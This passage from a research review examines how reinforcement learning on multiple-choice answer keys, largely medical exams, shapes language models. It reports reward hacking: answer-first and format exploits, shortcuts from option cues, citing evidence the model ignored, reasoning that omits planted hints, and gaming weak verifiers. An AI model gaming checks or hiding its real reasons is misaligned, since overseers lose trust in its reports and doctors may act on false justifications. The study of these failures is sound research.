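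### New ability or more reliable answers

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it solve familiar ones more often. As Pronesti and colleagues summarise the debate, Yue and colleagues found that it mostly makes existing solutions easier to sample, while Wen and colleagues argued that this finding depends on how success is measured. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

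$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For a difficult problem without answer options, giving a model many attempts is a reasonable test of what it can solve. If the untrained model never succeeds and the trained model does, training has probably added to what the model can do. On multiple-choice questions, the test soon becomes useless as the number of attempts grows, because a model that guesses is likely to pick the right option at least once.

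| Type of question | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, blind guessing | 25% | 68% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Ten options, blind guessing | 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Open-ended, right once in 1,000 attempts | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

Pass@16 can barely show a large improvement on a multiple-choice exam. Suppose an untrained model can work out 40% of the questions on a four-option exam and guesses blindly on the rest, and training raises the 40% to 80%. Its single-attempt score rises from 55% to 85%, but its pass@16 rises only from 99.4% to 99.8%.

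Training can make pass@k fall while the model improves. If the trained model gave the same answer every time and was right on 85% of the questions, its pass@16 would also be 85%. The untrained model would still score 99.4% because its guesses vary. The score would drop only because the trained model had stopped guessing. Removing the answer options avoids this problem. So does counting an attempt as successful only if its reasoning is sound, as Wen and colleagues did in mathematics.

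In the small AlphaMed experiments, training Llama on 1,200 MedQA questions raised its average across six exams by 8.2 points. The key to a four-option question contains at most two bits of information, so the keys to all 1,200 contain at most 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes, about as much as two or three sentences of text. That is too little to supply the medical facts behind the improvement. The questions also contain medical information, but GRPO trains the model on its own responses, not on the text of the prompt. The model must already have contained most of the facts it needed.

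Training on answer keys may still teach a model to solve cases that it never solved before using only facts it already knew, for example by checking each drug against the patient's history. Even if training only makes the model more reliable, that helps a doctor who asks once and would probably miss an answer that the model finds in one attempt out of ten. But a model that has never learned that nitrofurantoin is unsuitable for a kidney infection is unlikely to learn it from an answer key that gives only the letter E. A developer who wants to add such facts needs to train the model on text that states them.

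## Shortcuts through the options, and performance without them

Most of the tests on which trained models improved were still multiple-choice, but a doctor with a real question rarely supplies a list of options. Several teams have measured how much of a model's score depends on the options, and a few have tested how multiple-choice training affects open-ended answers.

### How a list can give away the answer

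Sometimes the right option looks different from the rest. Exam writers often word the right answer more carefully so that nobody can dispute it. If option E for the pregnant patient read "nitrofurantoin, provided that her kidney function is normal" and the others were bare drug names, a model could pick E for its length. The right option can also stand out by subject. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a school question about which object best demonstrates a reaction that releases heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. The shortcut stopped working when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

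In other questions, the right option shares the most parts with the other options, because people often write distractors by changing one part of the right answer. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about an actress's date of birth with seven options. The right answer is C, 5 July 1984. Three of the seven dates fall on the 5th, four are in July and three are in 1984. No other day, month or year appears as often, and only C combines all three, so anyone could find it without knowing who the actress is. The model in the example used worse reasoning, rejecting dates in June and July as too close to the New Year, but its choice of C would still have earned the full reward in training.

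Numerical options let a model work backwards. If a question asks which number satisfies x³ − 2x = 21 and the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the model can try each one and find that 3 works, since 27 − 6 = 21, without knowing how to solve the equation. It can also pick the option nearest to a rough result. A model that miscalculates a dose as 480 milligrams will choose 500 from a list of 50, 500 and 5,000, but a program grading open-ended answers would reject 480. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) examined cases in which a reasoning model, one trained to write a chain of thought before every answer, was right with the options and wrong without them. Choosing the nearest option explained only about 23% of these cases.

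### Hiding the question

In a 2024 test, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger found that four open-weight language models beat chance when given only the answer options. They suspected that the models were inferring the missing question.

Prompting a model this way reveals only the clues it already uses. Training a classifier on the options alone can uncover any clue that recurs across a test, so it more closely resembles training with an answer key. Chandak and colleagues took this approach in 2025, and Balepur and colleagues cite them for the view that models use such clues to bypass the task even when they are given the question. Raman and colleagues mention a very simple classifier, a decision tree made of a short series of yes-or-no rules, that scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, without using the questions.

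Balepur and colleagues ran options-only tests on 12 newer models, using 1,000 questions each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC (a set of school science questions). Every model beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The table shows results for five of the models on the two sets where guessing would give about 25% accuracy.

| Model, seeing only the options | ARC, direct answer | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, with reasoning |
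|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test when the models saw only the options, and in 25 of 36 when they also saw the question. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer hardly raised its options-only score. On SuperGPQA, the hardest set, when three models answered directly, they scored almost as well without the question as with it. The gap widened when they reasoned, so at least part of their score with the question then came from reading it.

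A high options-only score does not necessarily mean that the questions are bad. Balepur and colleagues read 180 chains of thought from three models and found five strategies: recalling facts about the options, discarding false statements, noticing patterns, inferring the question, and relying on a superficial cue, as when one model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. They consider only the superficial cues illegitimate, because the other strategies use skills that the question was meant to test, or harder ones. On ARC, when a model inferred a question and got the answer right, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it got the answer wrong. Chains of thought that mentioned a superficial cue had about half the odds of ending in the right answer, although the effect was not clear on MMLU.

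The list of drugs for the pregnant patient would allow the same kind of inference, though only for a model that knows pharmacology. Doctors use nitrofurantoin almost exclusively for urinary infections, so a model that saw only the options could guess the topic. Ciprofloxacin and doxycycline might then suggest a patient who should avoid both, perhaps because she is pregnant.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed test questions, also distinguishes between ways of answering correctly without seeing the question. Models scored much higher on questions they could answer from the options alone, but slightly lower on questions the toolkit flagged as containing a shortcut.

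A strategy can be legitimate in an exam and still be a poor one to reward in training, where it matters more whether the strategy works without a list of options. A model that knows nitrofurantoin does not treat kidney infections can use that fact to answer a doctor's open-ended question. Inferring a hidden question from its options would not help, because the doctor has already asked the question and there are no options.

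### How much the options add

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 sets of questions, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and several sets of mathematics problems. They compared scores with and without options on questions for which a program could mark a free-text answer. They call the extra accuracy that comes from the options *exploitation* and define it as

$$E = \left(A_{MC}-\frac{1}{k}\right)-A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

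where $A_{MC}$ is the accuracy with options, $A_{FT}$ is the accuracy in free text and $k$ is the number of options. The formula subtracts the score that a model would get if it answered what it could without the options and guessed blindly on the rest.

Suppose a model scores 60% in free text and 85% with four options. Blind guessing on the remaining 40% of questions would add 10 points, for an expected score of 70%. The 15 points above that are exploitation. The formula gives the same result: (0.85 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.15.

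An experiment by Liu, Li and colleagues provides real figures for this calculation. They added five plausible distractors to each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without options. The last two columns below apply the formula to their results.

| Model | Without options | With six options | Expected with blind guessing | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3% | 34% | 19.2% | 14.8 points |
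| Llama-3.3-70B | 14% | 39% | 28.3% | 10.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 68% | 53.3% | 14.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 77% | 57.5% | 19.5 points |

Qwen3-4B answered almost none of the questions correctly without options, but a third of them with options. Some of this gap may reflect weak knowledge rather than a shortcut. A person who cannot recall a date may still recognise it in a list, and the formula counts such recognition as exploitation.

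In Raman and colleagues' tests, every model with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when it saw the options before reasoning than when it was given none. The difference was even larger for reasoning models. After the researchers corrected for random guessing, nearly every model still scored higher with options.

Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance when models reasoned before seeing the options and then had to choose a letter immediately. This procedure does not work for most reasoning models because they start reasoning again as soon as they see the options. Qwen3 models are an exception because users can switch reasoning off for the second step, and they showed more exploitation of the options than any model without built-in reasoning.

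Seeing the options early does not always help. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested three AI agents that search through a video for evidence before answering. On all six tests, agents that saw the options only at the last step scored within 3.5 points of agents that had them from the start. The options seem to have helped mainly with the final choice rather than the search. Early options can help more with an equation, because a model can test each value instead of solving the equation.

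### Some of the gap comes from marking

Open-ended scores also depend on how strict the marking is. On EgoSchema, a video test, the model that Piercy and colleagues used without an agent scored 80.6% with options. Without options, it scored 22.6% under one AI judge and 30.2% under another. Matching the same free-text answers to the closest option gave a score of 73.9%. Most of the apparent loss on this test therefore came from the marking standard, although the matching may also have been generous to vague responses.

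The large gaps that Liu, Li and colleagues report have a similar weakness. They used a method called ReVeL to rewrite four multiple-choice tests for open-ended use. GPT-5's score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, fell from 79.2% to 59.5%, and GPT-5 mini's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 78.7% to 63.8%. But when they simply deleted the options from MMLU-Pro questions that still made sense without them, GPT-5 mini's score fell only from 87.3% to 85.9%.

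One likely reason is that about a fifth of the rewritten MMLU-Pro questions require a true-or-false verdict on every option. If one wrong verdict fails the whole question, a model that judges each of ten statements correctly 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of these questions. That would make the rewritten test harder than the original for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Smaller models lost more even in the simpler comparison. On MMMU, deleting the options lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 54.4% to 33.5%.

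### Removing the right answer from the list

Working backwards and choosing the nearest value both require the right answer to be in the list. Researchers can test for these shortcuts by replacing the right option with "none of the above". A model that has solved the problem should choose that option, because its answer is no longer listed. Liu, Li and colleagues made this change to every question in the comparison below.

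| Model and test | Original options | Right option replaced | No options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU-Pro | 71.0% | 22.9% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 81.0% | 54.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, MMLU-Pro | 87.3% | 70.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU | 54.4% | 45.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, MMMU | 80.9% | 72.3% | 69.5% |

Llama-3.3-70B could answer 61.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions without options, but it chose "none of the above" only 22.9% of the time when that was correct. On many questions, it must have picked a wrong option even though it could have produced the right answer. Such models seem to answer as if one of the substantive options must be right.

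Raman and colleagues used a more balanced design. They put "None of the above" in place of the right option in one out of every $k$ questions and in place of a random distractor in the others, so a model could not gain by always choosing it. Most models lost between 2 and 15 points. When "None of the above" was right, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose it 58% of the time and a wrong option the other 42%. It wrongly chose "None of the above" on only 6% of the other questions. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model did not simply favor the phrase.

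The change also made options-only tests harder, moving most scores closer to chance. When given only the options, reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. Their chains of thought suggest that they treated the item as a trick question.

### Harder options help but do not solve the problem

More numerous and more tempting distractors should make the options less revealing. Raman and colleagues checked this by comparing options-only scores on MMLU, which has four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. They put both on a scale where 0 is blind guessing and 1 is a perfect score:

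$$\frac{kA-1}{k-1}$$

Here $A$ is the options-only accuracy. A score of 32.5% with four options and a score of 19% with ten both come to 0.10.

MMLU-Pro was harder to exploit than MMLU for all but two models, both made by Mistral. But some clues remained. Most models without built-in reasoning still scored between 0.05 and 0.10 on MMLU-Pro, and reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than the others did on MMLU. Raman and colleagues conclude that harder distractors do not reliably prevent exploitation. Their results fit equally well with the milder conclusion that harder distractors usually reduce it. The comparison is also imperfect because MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in its questions as well as its options.

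These results suggest another check on the improved distractors of Guo and colleagues, which cut spurious rewards by more than half. Their procedure selects wrong options that a model tends to choose when it has read the question. It does not ensure that the machine-written distractors match the style of the expert's right answer, and a model could learn to spot the difference over thousands of questions. Training a classifier on only the options of the new questions would test for this.

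A summary of the 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model chooses is often a misleading guide to its actual mistake. A model that miscalculates and then picks the nearest distractor may not have made the error that distractor was designed to catch. This weakens the idea that each wrong option exposes a particular confusion, although a tempting distractor can still keep bad reasoning from being rewarded.

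### Favourite letters and shuffled options

A model can also favour a letter or position regardless of the option's content. Guo and colleagues' models, for example, chose A and B too often on ten-option questions after training on two-option questions. When Liu, Li and colleagues removed the right option and moved the remaining ones up, models often chose the letter that had originally been right, even though it now stood for a different option. The models may have memorised the letter from the published test.

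An uneven answer key would teach such a preference. If C is right on 40% of the four-option questions in a training set, a model that picks C whenever it does not know the answer earns reward 40% of the time instead of 25%. Shuffling the options each time a question appears removes this advantage, because every letter is right a quarter of the time. The program must update the key to match, and some options need rewording. "Both A and C" stops making sense after a shuffle, as does "none of the above" if it lands in the middle of the list. Raman and colleagues used "No other option is correct" for this reason.

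Shuffling does not remove clues in the options themselves. Suppose a developer presents a question in four orders, so that the right answer appears once in each position. A model that always picks C will be right once. A model that picks the longest option, or the date that has the most in common with the others, will choose the same option every time and may be right in all four orders. Consistent answers after shuffling therefore rule out a preference for one letter, but not these other shortcuts.

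### What training does to open-ended answers

Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models exploit options more than other models do. But the models also differ in size, original training and other training data, so this comparison does not show that answer-key training is the cause. Balepur and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with either GRPO or supervised finetuning. GRPO improved normal accuracy more, while options-only accuracy was about the same for both. Because both models were trained, this result does not show whether training raised options-only accuracy.

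Liu, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, on 5,000 multiple-choice questions from ViRL, a visual reasoning set. They tested the models with and without options, before and after training.

| Model and test | With options, before | With options, after | Without options, before | Without options, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MMMU | 46.6% | 50.9% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
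| 7B, MMMU | 51.6% | 56.4% | 21.4% | 17.1% |
| 3B, MMLU-Pro | 39.5% | 47.4% | 21.1% | 20.4% |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 53.4% | 53.6% | 27.6% | 27.0% |

The 7-billion-parameter model gained 4.8 points on MMMU with answer options and lost 4.3 without them. The other three open-ended losses were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 points, too small to show that training did harm, but they do show that the gains with options did not transfer to open-ended questions. For example, the smaller model gained 7.9 points on MMLU-Pro with options and nothing without them.

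The evidence of harm is stronger on the rewritten versions of the tests, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 31.9% to 25.3% on MMMU and from 39.0% to 32.4% on MMLU-Pro. Each test has about 900 to 1,000 questions, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain drops of 6.6 points. The table below averages four tests and includes a second training run, in which the researchers added ViRL's own open-ended questions to the multiple-choice ones.

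| Training questions | 3B, with options | 3B, open-ended | 7B, with options | 7B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Multiple choice only | 40.5% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Multiple choice and open-ended | 41.8% | 21.8% | 47.8% | 29.5% |

Adding open-ended questions removed the loss without lowering the multiple-choice scores, so the loss seems to come from training only on multiple-choice questions. This would fit with the results of Golden Goose, in which Lu and colleagues improved performance in mathematics and programming by adding multiple-choice questions to a collection of other problems.

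The training settings may have made the damage worse. Liu, Li and colleagues trained on each question up to ten times and left out the penalty that keeps a model close to its original version. AlphaMed's developers used each question about once. Some points may also have been lost because answers were in an unexpected format, as may have happened when Akter and colleagues trained a model on the MMLU split and tested it on mathematics.

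### Better scores on recordings the model cannot hear

Audio tests can separate what a model learns about the subject from what it learns about the question text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, trained two audio-language models on 10,446 multiple-choice questions about sounds, music and speech. They replaced the recordings with silence, either during the test or during training. The table shows the gains from GRPO, in percentage points, on two audio tests, MMAU and MMAR.

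| Model and test | Normal training and test | Silence during the test | Silence during training, real audio in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MMAU | 8.0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MMAR | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, MMAU | 14.8 | 11.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, MMAR | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.1 |

Qwen2-Audio-7B improved by 11.2 points on MMAU even when given no audio, so most of its normal gain did not depend on better use of the audio. Training it on silence still produced about half the gain. The pattern is less consistent on MMAR, where the smaller model gained little without the recordings.

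Part of the improvement came from learning to choose a listed option at all. Before training, Qwen2-Audio-7B gave an answer outside the list on 17.2% of MMAU questions, and GRPO reduced this to 7.6%. Wrong choices from the list fell by less, from 37.6% to 32.4%. Chen and colleagues also tested the models without options and report that the gains largely disappeared. Their questions concern recordings, so this may be less of a problem on a text-only medical exam, where the stem contains the facts of the case and learning to read it more carefully is useful.

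### Letters, full answers and mixed formats

Developers can keep the options but ask the model to write out its answer instead of a letter. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both ways in *OMNI-THINKER*, using general questions from SuperGPQA. On free-form prompts based on MMLU-Pro, the model trained to write full answers scored 51% and the model trained on letters scored 41%. The untrained model scored 41.5% in the paper's main results, so training on letters seems not to have helped with free-form prompts. On ordinary multiple-choice prompts, the letter-trained model scored slightly higher than the one trained to write full answers.

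The ten-point difference may not measure the ability to answer without options. During training, the full-answer model saw the right answer among up to 15 added wrong ones, without letters. It earned reward only if it reproduced the right text exactly. The paper is unclear about whether the free-form test also listed candidate answers. If it did, the model only had to copy one of them. Otherwise, exact matching would have rejected many correct answers that were worded differently, and a score of 51% would be surprisingly high.

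Li and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that training with a list of candidates improved general reasoning more steadily than training on fully open-ended questions. This counts against simply deleting the options. In Akter and colleagues' earlier experiments, removing the options helped slightly on average, and asking for only the letter worked better than asking for the letter and the option's text. Most of their tests were multiple-choice, which gave letter answers an advantage.

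Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, tested a mixture of formats more directly. They turned each of 11,842 questions from six exam-style tests into multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions. They then applied supervised finetuning to GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. A model passed a question in a given format if it answered at least two of three paraphrases correctly.

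| Training | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Open-ended | Passed in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Four formats for a random 30% of questions | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| Four formats for every question | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

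Training only on multiple choice raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points and left the open-ended score unchanged. Learning to favour one letter does not explain the gap, because the researchers had spread the right answers almost evenly over the positions. Using four formats for 30% of the questions raised the open-ended score by 4.1 points with the same number of training examples. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. Multiple-choice training moved the share of questions it passed in all four formats from 6.7% to 6.8%, while training on all four formats raised it to 13.4%.

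The mixed-format models had an advantage over the model trained only on multiple choice because they had practised the test's formats. The effect was much smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning problems. GLM4-9B's open-ended score there rose from 23.4% to 24.6% after training on all four formats and fell to 22.3% after multiple-choice training. Liu, Zheng and colleagues also used supervised finetuning, which does not reward the model's own reasoning, so a GRPO run with the same mixture might give different results.

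Larger models depend less on the format before this training. Without it, GLM4-32B passed 26.0% of the questions in all four formats, more than the 9-billion-parameter model did after full mixed-format training. The same training raised the larger model's pass rate to 31.1%.

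## The written reasoning when only the answer is scored

A doctor who asks a model about the pregnant patient will want to know why it recommends nitrofurantoin, to check the advice and judge whether it applies to the next patient. An answer key scores only the letter, so any change in the reasoning during training is a side effect. Researchers have seen the reasoning both improve and get worse.

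### A small model over one training run

The patient question comes from Med-RLVR, in which Zhang and colleagues recorded how a small model's reasoning changed during training. The model was the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. They trained it for ten passes over 10,178 MedQA questions. A response scored −1 if its format was wrong, 0 if only the letter was wrong, and 1 if both were right. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. PPO trains a second model to predict rewards and compares each response's reward with that prediction instead of with the rewards of other rollouts.

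For comparison, Zhang and colleagues finetuned the same base model on the questions and answer-key letters, again for ten passes, and tried three learning rates. The two models did about equally well on MedQA's test questions. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored about 8 points higher, or some 65 more right answers, which is well outside sampling error. The researchers suspect that finetuning taught shortcuts that work only on MedQA, while reinforcement learning taught reasoning that carries over to other exams.

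Part of the gap may arise simply because the model trained by reinforcement learning reasoned before it answered, while finetuning had taught the other model to give only a letter. Even without further training, reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19 points.

### Six stages of reasoning

Zhang and colleagues divided the training run into six stages.

| Stage | Their name for it | What the responses looked like |
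|---|---|---|
| 1 | Format failure | Short, unstructured answers without the required tags |
| 2 | Verbose formatter | Correct tags around very wordy reasoning |
| 3 | Concise structurer | Correct tags and shorter reasoning |
| 4 | Direct answer hacker | Thinking that opened with the answer and then explained it, in far fewer words |
| 5 | Step-by-step exploit | Reasoning placed before the thinking tags, with little more than the answer inside them |
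| 6 | Reintegrated reasoning | Brief reasoning back inside the tags, though some responses still showed the earlier tricks |

Even the tidy responses of stage 3 could contain poor reasoning. In one published example, the model had to choose which drug a 65-year-old man with asthma should take in addition to aspirin after acute chest pain. It wrote that he needed clopidogrel and a beta-blocker. It then rejected propranolol, which is a beta-blocker, as "not the best choice for this patient", and dismissed three other drugs in the same words. Propranolol can narrow the airways of someone with asthma, which is a good reason to reject it, but the model never mentioned the asthma. By stage 6, it answered the same question in two sentences, choosing clopidogrel because the man needed a drug against clotting. This answer no longer contained the contradiction, but it didn't discuss the other options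 either.

The change at stage 4 surprised Zhang and colleagues, who knew of no similar change in mathematics or coding. They suggest that the listed options narrow the range of answers so much that the model can do well by naming one immediately. When they penalised this, the model switched to other wordings that gave away the answer early. In a separate test, penalising wrong answers slightly lowered accuracy and made early answers more common. They saw similar patterns in Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect that a larger model, or one already finetuned to reason, might be less prone to the problem, but left testing this for later work.

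"Hacking" may be too strong a word for stage 4, since a response that opens with E earns no more than one that reaches E after careful thought. Training can still favour the early answer. If the model is right equally often either way, scoring against the answer key doesn't reward thinking first. The penalty for moving away from the original model also adds up over the tokens here, so longer responses tend to be penalised more. In mathematics, a model that states a number before calculating it will often be wrong, so training preserves the calculation. A model that recognises a familiar drug in a list loses less accuracy by answering first.

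### Three problems behind the same letter

These stages mix problems that need different remedies. The table shows these problems in invented responses to the patient question, all of which give E as the final answer.

| Problem | Response | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken format | A sound argument about the pregnancy, written outside the thinking tags | A program can check where the text stands |
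| Justification written after the choice | "The answer is E", followed by a true account of why the drug suits her | Change the reasoning or the evidence and see whether the answer changes |
| False argument for a true answer | She has a kidney infection, and nitrofurantoin works well in the kidneys | Someone who knows medicine has to read it |

A broken format is mainly a nuisance. A justification written after the choice can be correct, and the choice need not have been a guess, because the model does much computation before it writes anything. But the explanation did not produce the answer, so it is poor evidence of how the model will handle a slightly different patient. A false argument is the most dangerous of the three, because a doctor who believes it may give nitrofurantoin to someone who has a kidney infection. Guo and colleagues found spurious rewards of this third kind in about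 a quarter of responses on the original MedQA questions.

### Citing evidence the model did not need

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) tested whether a model uses the evidence it cites. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Before answering, the model searched medical guidelines, a drug database and research abstracts, then wrote a list of claims with a source for each. It first learned this procedure through supervised finetuning on about 38,000 worked examples, and was then trained with GRPO on 12,000 other questions. The middle column below shows the result when only the final answer earned reward. The last column shows the result when a right answer could earn reward only if the model's sources supported every claim.

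| Measure | After finetuning | GRPO, answer only | GRPO, answer and support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average of four tests | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Claims with no source or an unsupportive one | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Overlap with the claims physicians expected | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |

Rewarding only the answer made the model more accurate but nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues then replaced the search results with irrelevant text. The model trained on answers alone lost 5 points of accuracy, while the model that also had to support its claims lost 17. The answer-only model had apparently been answering largely from memory and citing sources that had little effect on its answers.

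An unsupported claim can still be true, since a model can recall a fact correctly and cite the wrong article for it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the claims, and physicians who checked its judgments largely agreed. After answer-only training, the average of five quality ratings rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 while the rating for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82, so the average alone would have hidden the problem. On a set of open-ended health consultations, the same training raised the accuracy score by 9.5 points and the safety score by only 0.8, which could be chance.

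*Clinical-R1* (2025) describes a related weakness in a 3-billion-parameter model. After ordinary GRPO, its answers often relied on broad associations rather than specific findings in the case, such as a laboratory value.

Outcome rewards can also teach a model to stop looking for evidence too soon. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, on simulated patients who revealed a finding only when asked. Each question carried a small penalty. In one case of dangerous abdominal pain, the ideal strategy was to ask for four findings before starting emergency treatment, but the model trained only on outcomes asked for one before committing to a decision. They selected that case as an illustration, and their test set for diagnosis contained only two high-risk patients. A multiple-choice exam could not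 reveal this failure, because the question stem provides every finding in advance.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A model can also write a plausible argument that omits the real reason for its choice. Researchers test for this by planting a hint. For example, a note beside the patient question might give C as the answer on file. If the model switched to ciprofloxacin because of the note but gave only medical reasons, its argument would omit the cause of the switch. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, trained models in settings where following such a hint earned reward. The models learned to use the hint but rarely mentioned it.

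The options in real exam questions can contain unintended clues that work like planted hints. If the right answer is often the longest, a model can earn reward by choosing the longest option and explaining the choice in terms of pharmacology, with no incentive to mention length. Someone reading the chains of thought would then miss the shortcut, although Balepur and colleagues did find some that openly mentioned a superficial cue.

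A more reliable test is to change the clue and see whether the answer changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes such a test for models trained on ordinary mathematics problems. The researchers add hints with wrong values and check whether the models' answers change. For an exam-trained model, a developer could lengthen a distractor without changing its meaning. If the model switches to that distractor, length influenced its choice, regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning.

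### A stricter check that removed a shortcut

In the hint experiments, researchers put the shortcut in the prompt. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a shortcut that arose from the check itself. Its tasks are logical rule-induction puzzles, not exam questions. The model reads descriptions of several trains, some heading east and some west, and has to write a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak verifier accepts any output that labels the given trains correctly, so a model can skip the rule and list the answers, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound".

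The stricter verifier renames every train and car, keeps their colours and other properties, and applies the model's output to the renamed puzzle. A real rule still works because it relies on properties such as colour, but a list of names fails because names such as "train 0" no longer exist.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for about 500 steps each. The two runs differed only in whether the verifier was weak or strict. In the run with the weak verifier, the two verifiers would have given similar rewards until about step 250, but by the end the weak one gave about 3.5 points more out of a possible 10. In the run with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the weak verifier caused the shortcut, though it comes from a single pair of runs.

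They also tested finished models on 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, used a shortcut on 368 of them and the full GPT-5 used one on 4, while models trained without RLVR used none. Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but not every such model used them. Two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR used none, and a later 32-billion-parameter version that had trained for longer used 13. Most shortcuts occurred on the harder puzzles, where finding a real rule takes more work.

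An answer key is an even weaker check, since it looks at only one letter, and the remedy is harder to apply. A program can rerun a logical rule on a renamed puzzle, but with only the letter E to work from, a developer would have to write variants of the patient question and have the model answer each one afresh. The answer should stay the same if the patient's name is changed, but not if she is moved to the last weeks of pregnancy.

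### Why outcome rewards might favour sound reasoning

*CARE* (2026), which proposes a training method for medical models, calls the general problem the "Right Answer, Wrong Reason" trap and describes it as an inevitable result of rewarding outcomes. By contrast, Wen and colleagues present a theorem in which GRPO makes correct reasoning more common as long as it reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

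They support the theorem with a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. If $G$ is the number of sampled responses to a question and $D$ is the number that pass both tests, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

Pass@$K$ is the chance that at least one of $K$ responses drawn from the group has the correct answer. CoT-Pass@$K$ also requires that response's reasoning to be correct. Suppose five of eight rollouts on the patient question choose E, the correct answer, but only three of the five reason correctly. For two attempts, Pass@$K$ is 1 − 3/28, or 89%, and CoT-Pass@$K$ is 1 − 10/28, or 64%.

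Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On two sets of competition problems, the original model caught up with enough attempts when only the final answer was scored. When the reasoning also had to be correct, a measure called CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead even at 1,024 attempts, because many of the original model's correct answers came from flawed reasoning. The benefit was less clear on two easier sets and absent on a set with many physics problems. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, checking each response several times, and the researchers read some of the hardest cases themselves.

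In the training run they recorded, the share of correct answers that came with correct reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered the easier training questions correctly on almost every attempt, but a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. Once every rollout in a group has the right answer, the key no longer affects the update, so flaws in the reasoning on that question remain unless training on other questions removes them. Exam questions with weak distractors would probably reach this point sooner.

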